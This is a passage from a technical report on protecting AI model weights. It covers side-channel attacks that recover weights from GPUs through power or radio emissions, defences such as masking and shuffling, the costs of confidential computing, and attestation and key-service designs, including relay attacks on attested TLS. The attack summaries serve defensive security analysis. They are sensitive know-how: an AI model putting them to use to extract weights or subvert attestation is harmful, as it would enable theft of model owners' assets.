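A microcontroller does roughly one multiplication at a time, while a GPU does thousands at once, so the signal from any one multiplication on a GPU is faint. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as drones and cameras, after removing the heatsinks.

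On the older Jetson Nano, extracting 16-bit weights took up to 20 million traces, which were recorded over ten days. On the Jetson Orin Nano, extracting 8-bit weights took 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most. Lower precision makes the attack easier because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. Owners of language models often reduce the precision of their weights to save memory, which can also make the weights easier to steal.

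Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes of computing on one GPU. In conference slides on *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing for a network with 5 million weights would cost about $50,000 to $60,000. At five minutes per weight, the work would take one GPU about 48 years, but an attacker can divide it among many GPUs. The team recovered weights from only the first two layers on one board and the first layer on the other, so the estimate holds only if the attack also works on deeper layers.

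Four of the five researchers returned to the Orin Nano for *Kraken*, this time attacking its Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. These cores are harder to attack because they do more at once, and the team also ran the chip at 920 megahertz instead of 625.

Horvath and colleagues turned some of this parallel work to their advantage. In their test network, one Tensor Core instruction multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs. The earlier attack predicted the power for one result and treated the rest as noise. The new one predicts the number of changed bits, *HD*, in all 16 results and adds them up:

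*P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆*

With this method they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer image network, but they did not attack the second layer.

It is unclear how many traces the new attack needed. *Kraken* gives the average as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts the lower figure with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* required. But *BarraCUDA* needed millions only for 16-bit weights on the older board. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, its average was already 300,000. The new attack therefore improves on that average about threefold if the 100,000 figure is right and not at all if the 300,000 figure is, although it worked on a harder target.

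The chip uses each weight several times during a run, so the attacker can combine the signals from different moments. This reduces the number of traces needed more clearly than the previous refinement. With three moments combined, the correct value for one example weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

The attack also depended on choosing the inputs. The chip adds four products before it stores the result, so the attacker would normally have to guess four 8-bit weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero, leaving one weight with 256 possible values. They expect an attack without this step to need more traces, but did not try one.

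### Listening from a metre away

In the other half of *Kraken*, the team put an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, with a pane of glass in between. The card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about 1.24 billion weights. The team recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the repeats to reduce noise.

Horvath and colleagues targeted one weight in each of the query, key and value matrices in the model's attention layers. The card adds eight products before storing the result, and they assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. That left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. When they ranked these by correlation, the right value came first for the query matrix, fifth for the key and twelfth for the value.

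This shows that information about the weights reaches an antenna a metre away, but the attack recovered only one weight outright and needed seven others to do it. Horvath and colleagues call it a proof of concept that is not yet practical. Distance matters, since 1 million traces at 25 centimetres without the glass gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimetres.

The length of an answer is much easier to determine, because each token requires one pass through the model and each pass appears as a separate burst in the recording.

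### How much work an adapter would take

A LoRA adapter on a public base model is a far smaller target than a whole model. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 16 layers. Its query matrices measure 2,048 by 2,048, and its value matrices 2,048 by 512. Suppose an owner adds an adapter of rank 8 to both. The number of weights in the adapter is

*16 × 8 × [(2,048 + 2,048) + (2,048 + 512)] = 851,968*

or about 0.85 million.

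A realistic attacker doesn't know the other seven weights in each group of eight. The stored result is *wx + s*, where *w* is the weight the attacker wants, *x* is its input and *s* is the unknown sum of the other seven products. If *s* stays the same from run to run, the attacker can guess *w* and *s* together. There are about 2¹² likely values for *w* and 2³² for *s*, so each weight takes up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion.

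If a sensor could pick up each multiplication separately, the attacker would have to guess only *w*. The totals differ enormously:

| Target | Weights | Guesses if only the sum leaks | Guesses if each product leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter | 0.85 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁹ |
| Full Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 6.3 × 10¹² |

If one GPU could test a billion guesses a second, a thousand GPUs would need about six months to find the adapter from the sums, and about 690 years to find the full model. A government or a large company could manage the search for the adapter but not the one for the full model.

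Even the six-month figure is too favourable to the attacker, because it assumes that they can hold *s* constant while changing *x*. An attacker can do this with an image classifier by choosing the pixels. The user of a language model chooses only tokens, and each token has a fixed vector, called its embedding. In Llama 3.2 1B, an embedding has 2,048 numbers, and the attacker can't change just one of them. For the same reason, they can't use the Orin Nano attack's method of setting the unwanted inputs to zero.

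Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. It is unclear how the Tensor Cores carry out these multiplications, and nobody has shown that a probe can tell them apart. If a probe could, an attacker would need only a few trillion guesses to recover even the full model, and a single GPU could test them in less than two hours at the rate assumed above. The protection therefore comes more from the difficulty of the measurement than from the number of weights.

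Some owners merge the adapter into the base model before running it, so the chip never multiplies by the adapter's own weights. This barely changes the total number of weights an attacker must recover. The attacker can recover some of the merged weights and subtract the public base weights. Eight rows and eight columns of the difference are normally enough to reconstruct a rank-8 matrix. But the differences are often small, and rounding to 16 bits may hide part of them.

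### Power sensors

Coarser measurements still reveal a model's architecture. Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered the detailed structure of a neural network from the signal of a $3 magnetic sensor placed on a GPU's power cable.

Some attackers don't need their own sensor, because NVIDIA's GPUs measure their power use and temperature, and on many systems any user can read the results. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took these readings about seven times a second on an A40, a data-centre GPU. They identified which family a language model belonged to with 95 percent accuracy, and worked out how many layers and attention heads it had. They let the GPU cool to 28 degrees before each recording, which would not happen on a busy server. Mohammadi and colleagues describe DeepTheft, a similar attack on ordinary processors.

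NVIDIA responded that operators should turn these readings off for confidential computing and for GPUs divided with MIG. Not every system follows that advice. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test on an A100 in which a program without administrator rights, confined to one small MIG instance, could read the whole GPU's power use.

These readings are far too infrequent to recover weights. The same researchers took one every 20 milliseconds, and an A100 running at 1.41 gigahertz completes about 28 million clock cycles in that time, so each reading combines the effects of a huge number of multiplications.

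Renting the whole GPU keeps other customers away from its sensors. But the operator can still measure the server's power draw, or attach a sensor to the power cable as Maia and colleagues did.

### What changes in a data centre

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that recovers weights from a data-centre GPU such as the H100 through its power use or radio emissions, with confidential mode on or off. The risk to these GPUs is extrapolated from experiments on small boards and one desktop card.

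The attack should be harder on an H100 server module than on the Jetson boards. The H100 module has 132 streaming multiprocessors, while the Jetson Orin Nano has eight. *BarraCUDA* suggests using several probes at once to cover a large GPU, which would raise the cost. The H100 module can also draw 700 watts, so an attacker can't simply replace its heatsink with a fan, as the researchers did with the Jetson boards. However, the researchers picked up usable signals from power-supply components next to the chip, so an attacker may not need to reach the chip itself.

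A large model is also spread over several GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer, so the attacker would have to measure all of them. In a rack of 72 GPUs, dozens of nearby GPUs would be doing similar work at similar frequencies, inside metal cases that block some of the radiation. No one has published measurements of how much the nearby GPUs or the cases reduce the signal.

The protection that batching gives is harder to judge. On the Orin Nano, processing 16 inputs at once instead of one raised the number of traces needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000, but the attacker in that test knew all 16 inputs. On a commercial server, most of the batch would be other people's prompts, which would add noise to the attacker's signal. The leakage tests in *Kraken* also avoided this noise, by filling the batch with copies of one input.

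Collecting enough traces is probably not the main difficulty. A server that makes 50 passes through a model each second completes 2 million in about 11 hours. An attacker who can leave a device in place for weeks could record many times more, if the device can pick up the signal at all.

### Shielding, masking and shuffling

A metal enclosure around the server weakens the radio waves that escape. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to prevent attacks that use distant antennas, without any change to the software. Shielding doesn't stop someone who can open the enclosure and place a probe inside.

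Masking changes the computation so that the measurements no longer depend on the secret. For each run, the program splits a weight into two random parts that add up to it. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7 in one run, and 3 and 2 in the next. If the input is 4, the program calculates 48 − 28 = 20 in the first run and 12 + 8 = 20 in the second. Neither part on its own reveals anything about the weight, so the attacker's predictions for 5 no longer match the power use.

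The chip still processes both parts of each weight, so an attacker who measures both can combine the signals, though this requires more traces. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes this as the expected attack on its own masked design and adds shuffling to make it harder. *Kraken*'s method of combining signals from different moments in a run comes from attacks on masked ciphers. Splitting each weight into more parts helps, but each additional part requires more multiplication.

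Shuffling randomises the order of the multiplications on every run. If a product can occur at any of *p* moments, the attacker looks at the right moment in only one run out of *p*, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of about *p²*. With 100 possible positions, an attack that needed 300,000 traces would need 3 billion. Neural networks suit this defence better than ciphers do, because they contain far more multiplications that can run in any order. In tests of *BlackJack* (2023), a hardware shuffling design, the attack always produced a wrong weight.

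The shuffle order also has to be secret, because an attacker who learns it from the program's timing or power use can put the traces back in sequence. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a version of the standard shuffling algorithm that resists such side channels.

Defences with less overhead have performed poorly. One of them, MACPruning, saves computation by randomly skipping first-layer multiplications that have little effect on the answer. The skips shift the timing of later operations, which was meant to make the number of traces an attacker needs grow exponentially. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) showed that the program always performs the important multiplications and takes a different branch for the others. The branches look different in a power trace, so an attacker can cut out the unimportant steps and align the rest. The attack targeted the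 first eight weights of each neuron in a small network and recovered 96 percent of the important ones. Removing the branches would not be enough, because the program would still treat important weights differently.

Masking and shuffling both need changes to the software that runs the model, and *BarraCUDA* calls protecting NVIDIA's own software an open problem. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

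## What the protections cost

A confidential VM or GPU may do less work per hour, and a reserved server may stand idle for part of the day while its owner pays for it. Engineers also have to adapt the software, check attestation reports and install patches. Researchers have mostly measured the lost speed, but idle hardware can cost an owner far more.

### A fast GPU on a slow link

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic, because the GPU works on decrypted data in its own memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a B300, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, attached to a TDX virtual machine. Large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed.

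Moving data between the VM and the GPU is much slower, because the data has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer. The transfer rate from the VM to the B300 fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second when the program used a single session on the GPU. Small transfers are slower too, because each one needs some setup regardless of size.

Confidential mode also stops transfers from overlapping. Normally a program can start a transfer and do other work until it finishes, and several transfers can run at once. In confidential mode the program has to wait, and transfers in the same session go one at a time. Software for running language models depends heavily on overlap, so it loses more speed than the arithmetic does:

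| Task on a B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests at a limited rate, GPT-OSS-120B | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Generating text, Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Generating text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −24.7% |
| Generating text, Gemma-4-26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
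| Restoring a saved prompt, time to first token | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. In another test, the same dense model lost 22 percent. The last row concerns the KV cache, the intermediate results a model keeps for the text it has already read. Some services move this cache to main memory when the GPU's memory is full and copy it back later, and a large transfer delays the answer.

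Most of these figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware, so small differences between them mean little. The large losses are more convincing because Yin and Wang found their cause and recovered much of the lost speed. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, normally prepares the next token while it is still copying out the last one. In confidential mode the copying can't overlap with other work, and trying to make it overlap wastes time. Turning off the overlap with one setting raised the dense model's speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode. The time to restore a saved prompt fell from 935 to 413 milliseconds. The Qwen mixture-of-experts model stayed about 5 percent slower than in normal mode with the same setting, because choosing experts requires extra small transfers at every step.

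Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their performance. The same workload lost about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300, because the B300 sped up the arithmetic but not the transfers.

### Why another study found a loss of 1 to 3 percent

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of only 1 to 3 percent for well-configured language models on a server with eight B200s. Both studies come from companies that work on confidential computing and have an interest in a low figure. But the gap between the studies' results comes mostly from differences in software and workload.

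Without patches, the B200 server also slowed down. Qwen3-8B ran 34 to 39 percent slower on one GPU with the standard version of SGLang, another serving program. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying of each new token to a separate thread, so the main program no longer had to wait for it. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU ran within 1 percent of normal speed at every load they tried, although one combination of long prompts and long answers still ran 6.5 percent slower.

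Yin and Wang tried the same idea on the B300. At their highest load, it raised the speed from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second. The speed in normal mode was 6,020, so it recovered about half the loss.

The slowdown also depends on the number of commands sent to the GPU. On the B200, launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. A test program that launched about 181 kernels per step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded all the launches as one CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay after a single command, the ratio fell to 1.04.

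The two studies' findings on small transfers still differ. Yin and Wang infer a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per transfer, while Asad and Grunseid measured only 3 to 6 microseconds for setting up the encryption. Yin and Wang did not trace the transfers inside NVIDIA's driver, so their explanation of the slowdown is less certain than the slowdown itself.

Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, which adds overhead when a model is spread over several GPUs. The encryption reduced the link's bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent on the B200s. The effect on the model's overall performance depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3 percent of its performance on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four, when 32 users at a time sent prompts of 1,024 tokens and received answers of 2,048.

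The loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4 percent when answers were only 256 tokens long. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so reading the prompt adds less to the overall loss when the answer is long. A service that sorts emails into categories would lose more than one that writes reports. GPUs exchange data constantly during training, and each training step took 11 to 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers.

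### Results on the older H100

Test results on Hopper GPUs vary just as widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a performance loss of 4 to 8 percent for Llama 2 7B on an H100, with the smallest losses for large batches and long prompts. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) compared serving programs on AMD and Intel hosts and found losses of 1 to 13 percent for vLLM and 3 to 66 percent for SGLang, depending on the model. Keeping part of a model in main memory raised the overhead above 150 percent.

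Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured inference speed on an H100 rented from Google Cloud. Confidential mode slowed Mistral-7B from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820, a loss of 17 percent. The paper reports these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the slower speed. Those larger percentages are the amount of extra hardware the owner needs to restore the original output. The paper recommends reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a starting point.

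In these tests, the larger model also reached its limit sooner. In confidential mode it gained nothing beyond 32 simultaneous requests, while in normal mode it kept improving up to about 40. An owner who tests only at low load could therefore buy too little hardware.

### Models that run on the processor

When a model runs on the CPU, its weights never cross the link to a GPU, but the CPU has to decrypt them each time it reads them from main memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors and found that SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2 percent compared with bare metal, and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7 percent. Part of the TDX loss comes from using a virtual machine, since an ordinary VM reduced throughput by 1.8 to 5.4 percent.

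The loss rose to between 12 and 24 percent when TDX used both processors in a two-processor server. The processors have to encrypt the data they exchange, and TDX ignored instructions to keep data in the memory nearest the core using it. With SGX, the overhead reached 230 percent.

Owners can recover much of this speed:

- Keep the model on one processor if it fits.
- Turn off sub-NUMA clustering, which divides one processor's memory into zones. It raised the overhead from about 5 percent to 42 percent.
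- Use AMX, which made the model much faster and also reduced TDX's overhead, although its timing can leak information about the weights.
- Process more requests together, so that the processor does more arithmetic for each weight it reads. In the best case, the overhead fell to 2 percent.

Chrapek and colleagues did not test SEV-SNP on a processor, but they expect it to perform much like TDX because the two work in similar ways. Measured overheads for SEV-SNP vary widely. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports 0.8 percent for multiplying a matrix by a vector, about 3 percent for an in-memory database and 20 percent for a small program that recognises handwritten digits. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) reports 8 to 14 percent for training image classifiers, and *Parma* (2023) reports 26 percent for an AI server.

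Memory access explains part of the variation. *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports that one database query needed 1.23 times as many instructions under SEV-SNP but 2.25 times as many clock cycles. The paper attributes the extra cycles to the ownership checks in the Reverse Map Table, which slow each memory access. A program that does a lot of arithmetic on cached data avoids most of that delay.

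### Turning off SMT

An owner may want to turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), since attacks such as StackWarp need it. AMD's *Simultaneous Multithreading* (2025) says that programs that benefit from SMT often run 30 to 50 percent faster with it. Turning it off would therefore slow them by 23 to 33 percent. It would save almost no electricity, because SMT adds very little to the processor's power use. AMD has a commercial reason to praise SMT, which most rival Arm processors lack, but Larabel (2025) reached a similar conclusion from independent tests in *SMT Remains Very Advantageous For 5th Gen AMD EPYC Performance*.

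AI models that run on the processor lose much less when each core is limited to one thread. Matrix multiplication already keeps a core's arithmetic units busy, so a second thread has little to use. *Visor* (2020), a paper on analysing video inside a TEE, reports a loss of 5 percent for its own software, which uses those units heavily, and 30 percent for an ordinary version. In the Graphcore tests, a second thread per core did not speed up training. Llama 2 even ran faster when Chrapek and colleagues hid the second thread from the TDX virtual machine.

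If the model runs on a GPU, the performance loss depends on how busy the CPU is, because encrypting large transfers in confidential mode can occupy about one CPU core per GPU.

Many owners can leave SMT on if the server has AMD's microcode fix for StackWarp. AMD (2026) has also published the design of Enhanced SMT Protection. With this feature, while a confidential VM runs on one thread of a core, the other thread can only stay idle or run the same VM. This keeps the hypervisor and other customers off the core but still lets the VM use both threads.

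### Paying for idle hardware

The surcharge for a single-tenant server can be small. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine* price page lists sole tenancy, confidential VMs and GPUs separately from the basic virtual machine. CloudPriceCheck's *GCP Persistent Disk Pricing (2026)* (2026), a copy of Google's price list, puts the sole-tenancy premium for C3 machines at $0.0004 an hour per gigabyte of memory. That would add 40 cents an hour for a server with 1,000 gigabytes, plus any premium on the processor cores. The same list puts a reserved H100 at $4.57 an hour, or $36.56 for eight. C3 machines have no GPUs, but the same memory premium on an eight-H100 server with 1,000 gigabytes would add only about 1 percent to the price of its GPUs.

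The larger cost is the hardware that the customer rents but doesn't use. If a model fills all eight GPUs in a server, its owner already pays for the whole machine on an ordinary cloud service, so single tenancy adds little more than the surcharge. If a model fits on one GPU, reserving the whole server makes each token cost eight times as much, unless there are enough users to keep eight copies of the model busy.

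Bare metal has the same problem, because the customer has to rent the whole machine. Google's A4X Max bare-metal server, for example, comes with four B300 GPUs, according to the *Google Cloud Compute Engine Pricing Guide*.

Confidential computing can also leave hardware idle. Because NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't let customers share a GPU, a customer running a very small model has to pay for a whole one. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang could assign only one, two, four or eight GPUs to a confidential VM, so a customer whose model needs three has to pay for four.

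A small model may be cheaper to run in a TEE on the processor than on a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of running Llama 2 7B on an Intel processor with TDX and on a confidential H100. For the processor, they used Google's prices for spare capacity. With few requests at a time, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token. At a batch size of 128, the costs were about equal.

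### Cost per token

An owner can combine price, idle time and lost speed in one formula:

*cost per token = hourly price / (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation × (1 − slowdown))*

Utilisation is the share of the server's capacity in use, and slowdown is the share of normal speed lost to the protection. Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $36.56 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens per second, or 18 million an hour. The price covers only the GPUs, and the speed is an assumption.

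| Utilisation | Slowdown | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | $2.54 |
| 80% | 3% | $2.62 |
| 80% | 20% | $3.17 |
| 40% | None | $5.08 |
| 40% | 20% | $6.35 |

A fall in utilisation from 80 to 40 percent doubles the cost per token. A 20 percent slowdown multiplies it by 1.25, and together they multiply it by 2.5. In this example, the slowdown from even a poorly tuned confidential GPU adds less to the cost than the fall in utilisation.

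The two factors multiply only if the owner buys more hardware to make up for the lost speed. A company with a single server at 40 percent utilisation produces 7.2 million tokens an hour. If confidential mode makes the server 20 percent slower, its maximum output is 14.4 million tokens an hour, so it can handle the same requests by running at 50 percent utilisation. The hourly bill doesn't change and a million tokens still cost $5.08, although users wait a little longer. In the B300 test with a limited rate of requests, the GPU also had time to spare, and output fell by only 1.1 percent.

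The slowdown costs money for a large service that runs its servers near their limit. If each server became 20 percent slower, the service would need 25 servers to do the work that 20 did before.

### Debugging, attestation and patches

Confidential mode makes performance problems harder to find. NVIDIA turns off the tools that show how long each kernel takes, because an attacker could use the same information as a side channel. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's usual timer could report negative times. Some programs use that timer to choose the fastest way to do a calculation, so they may choose badly until somebody switches them to another clock.

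The remaining figures can also be misleading. After some tests, a GPU showed 100 percent utilisation while running slower than it should, and only a restart cleared the fault. One early measurement showed a 16 percent performance loss for a workload whose actual loss was 2 percent.

The operator may also lose some monitoring. AMD advises restricting the hypervisor's access to the processor's power readings to block PowerHooK, an attack that uses them to recover parts of encryption keys. Operators may want those readings to manage electricity and cooling.

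Attestation takes little computing time. An AMD processor needs about 4.4 milliseconds to produce a report, and ten simultaneous requests take about 44 milliseconds because the processor handles them one by one. Keeping the checks up to date is more work. Because the signing key depends on the firmware version, each update requires a new certificate from AMD, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026). Until that certificate is available, a server may run the new firmware but sign with the key for the old version. An owner who raises the minimum version too early will reject a server that already has the patch.

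The checking program also needs different rules for different processor families, because newer families arrange the version numbers differently. Some cloud providers use a signing key that doesn't identify the individual processor, so an owner who wants to accept only processors on an approved list has to find out which kind of key the provider uses.

Patches can interrupt the service. Operators can load AMD's microcode patch for StackWarp on a running server, according to the security firm Rescana, but a new BIOS requires a restart. A company with one server must then accept the downtime or add a spare, which doubles its hardware bill. For a company with ten servers, a spare adds only 10 percent.

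After a restart, the weights have to cross the slow link to the GPU again. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto the B300 with vLLM's standard method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening eight sessions in advance and sending the weights through all of them at once.

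## Combining dedicated hardware with confidential computing

A model's owner can run it in a confidential VM on a dedicated server. The dedicated server keeps other customers off the hardware, and the confidential VM prevents whoever runs the host from reading the VM's memory directly. How much protection the confidential VM adds depends on who runs the hypervisor.

### Who the TEE guards against

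Renting a dedicated host removes other tenants, and with them attacks through shared caches and memory controllers and VM escapes like the one on DigitalOcean. The provider still runs the hypervisor, however. A confidential VM prevents the provider's administrators, and anyone who takes over their systems, from reading the weights directly from memory, but they can still count page faults and single-step the VM.

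On bare metal, the customer installs the hypervisor and runs the confidential VM on it, so the provider's staff have no hypervisor from which to single-step the VM. The TEE mainly protects against an intruder who has broken into the customer's host software, for example through a monitoring tool, and against the firmware the provider controls. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) prefer bare metal partly because it resists most side-channel attacks run from the hypervisor.

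That advantage disappears if the provider secretly runs its own hypervisor underneath. An ordinary attestation report would not reveal it, because the report describes the VM and the processor but not the hypervisor. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology can measure the hypervisor as it starts and record the result in the server's TPM, where the customer can check it. Rezabek and colleagues built their system this way on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. They could not do the same with SEV-SNP, which measures a VM only at launch.

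A cheaper option is to encrypt the whole memory without using a confidential VM. This prevents a thief who removes a memory module from reading the weights. But the processor decrypts the data for any software with access to it, so an administrator or an intruder in the hypervisor can still read the unencrypted weights. There is also no signed report to confirm that encryption is on, so a tenant has to trust the provider. Memory encryption alone makes more sense in the owner's building, where the owner's staff can check the setting.

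### Who holds the key to the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a reference design for running a secret model on a server that the model's owner doesn't trust. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Anthropic says in its announcement, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, that it is still researching and building the technology.

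Starting the model works much like the SEV-SNP launch described earlier, except that a key service checks the attestation report and releases the key. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. The TEE starts with a loader, a program that can decrypt and run a model. The loader contains no secrets, so everyone involved can inspect its code. The loader sends the key service its attestation report and the encrypted data key. If the loader is an approved version, the service decrypts the data key and returns it, encrypted with the public key in the report.

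The owner has to decide where to run the key service:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but the provider can get at it. An attacker who steals the owner's administrator account could also decrypt the weights after editing a single access rule.
- A machine that the owner controls elsewhere avoids both problems. The owner then has to build the service, defend it and make sure that it checks attestation reports correctly.
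- The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the master key never leaves it. Some confidential VMs have no private permanent storage, so the service might have to keep the key in memory and never shut down.

A key service that runs inside the TEE relies heavily on the TEE's isolation. An attacker who breaches the TEE with something like Mior would find the master key, which may also unlock other models.

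Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into two groups. Systemic risks come from the components and include flaws in the processor's or GPU's isolation, tampering before delivery, and broken cryptography. Introduced risks come from the owner's mistakes. If the key service still accepts a retired loader with a known bug, an attacker can start that loader and exploit the bug. An attacker who compromises the computer that builds the loader can add code that copies the weights. To detect this, each party can compile the same source code separately and compare the results.

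Someone who steals the encrypted weights can also keep them for years in the hope of getting the key later. The paper suggests that owners of especially risky models keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

The paper lists side channels among the systemic risks, and its main advice for these is to watch for new flaws and install patches quickly. That doesn't help with leaks that AMD has no plans to patch, such as those through page faults. The paper also leaves out the links between GPUs, which carry data unencrypted on Hopper.

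### Why the key must depend on where the machine is

An attestation report shows what software a processor is running but not where the processor is. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from their own server, as in *TEE.fail*, can forge a report and request the weights. Guards at the data centre do not prevent this, because the attacker never goes there. If a key service accepts any genuine processor, its security depends on how well every such processor is protected, wherever it is.

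The key service can instead accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version that uses each processor's unique number. The organisation that runs the servers signs a certificate for each number. The key service checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the processor's number has a certificate. A key stolen from an unapproved processor doesn't work, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor's number. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel servers. If the organisation sells a server or suspects tampering, it can cancel the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

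Other methods differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Relies on that organisation's guards |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Works only on Intel |
| VLEK, a special signing key | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD | Intended only for cloud providers |
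| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations together | Intel and AMD | Registration takes a lot of work |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel so far | Needs a TPM, which takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds to respond |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public list that matches processor numbers to buildings. Its members check each machine, for instance by visiting it, and a majority must approve each entry. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, no single group can change the list.

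Rezabek and colleagues built Data Center Execution Assurance to stop an attacker who runs the VM on a machine at home but forwards all TPM requests to a rented server in a real data centre. The evidence from the VM and the TPM would be genuine, but it would come from different machines. To prevent this, the VM includes a fingerprint of the TPM-backed signing key in its own attestation report, and that key works only if the host has started approved software. The system therefore also checks the hypervisor, which a list of processors can't do. This matters because a dishonest provider could spy on the VM by running a modified hypervisor on an approved server. The check is weaker when the provider manages the host, because the provider then controls the virtual TPM and issues its certificates.

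None of these methods detects an insider who attaches a device to an approved server. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider wouldn't do this, because it would lose more by getting caught than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable for most customers, but less so for those whose models a government wants, since the government might force the provider to cooperate. An approved list doesn't stop Mior either, because the forged report comes from a processor that is on the list.

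### Relaying a report from another machine

Even a genuine attestation report doesn't prove that the owner is connected to the machine it describes, because of the weakness in attested TLS that SC Media covered in July 2026. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to when the server sends its report.

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys. The vulnerable systems send the attestation report during the handshake, before the final keys exist, so the report can't include anything derived from those keys. In the simplest attack, the client connects to the attacker's machine and sends it a random number. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine server, receives a fresh report and passes it to the client. The client accepts the report and then sends its secrets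 encrypted with keys the attacker holds.

Some systems also put the server's public key in the report. The attacker then needs the matching private key, and researchers disagree about how likely the attacker is to get it. Sakurai argues that the key could leak from a sound TEE only through a physical attack, so an approved list of well-guarded servers would prevent the relay. Sardar and colleagues reply, in effect, that a key can also be guessable from the start. On some Zen 5 processors, an instruction for generating random numbers could return numbers that weren't random enough and still report success. Sardar and colleagues don't show that this flaw exposed a key in any attested TLS service.

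The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, higher than Fabricked's or Staleus's. This comparison is not very reliable, because Fabricked's score understates the attack and TEE.fail has no score. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing.

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when it can include a value derived from the two computers' shared secret. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to this method in September 2026. Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable at that time. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another fix. It proves that the server's temporary TLS key came from inside the confidential VM, and it holds back traffic until the client has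 checked this. It needs no changes to existing applications.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives the weights some extra protection because the key service encrypts the data key with the public key in the report. An attacker who relays the report therefore receives only ciphertext, unless the loader's private key has leaked. Users' prompts have this protection only if the user's software encrypts them the same way.

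### What the highest security levels require

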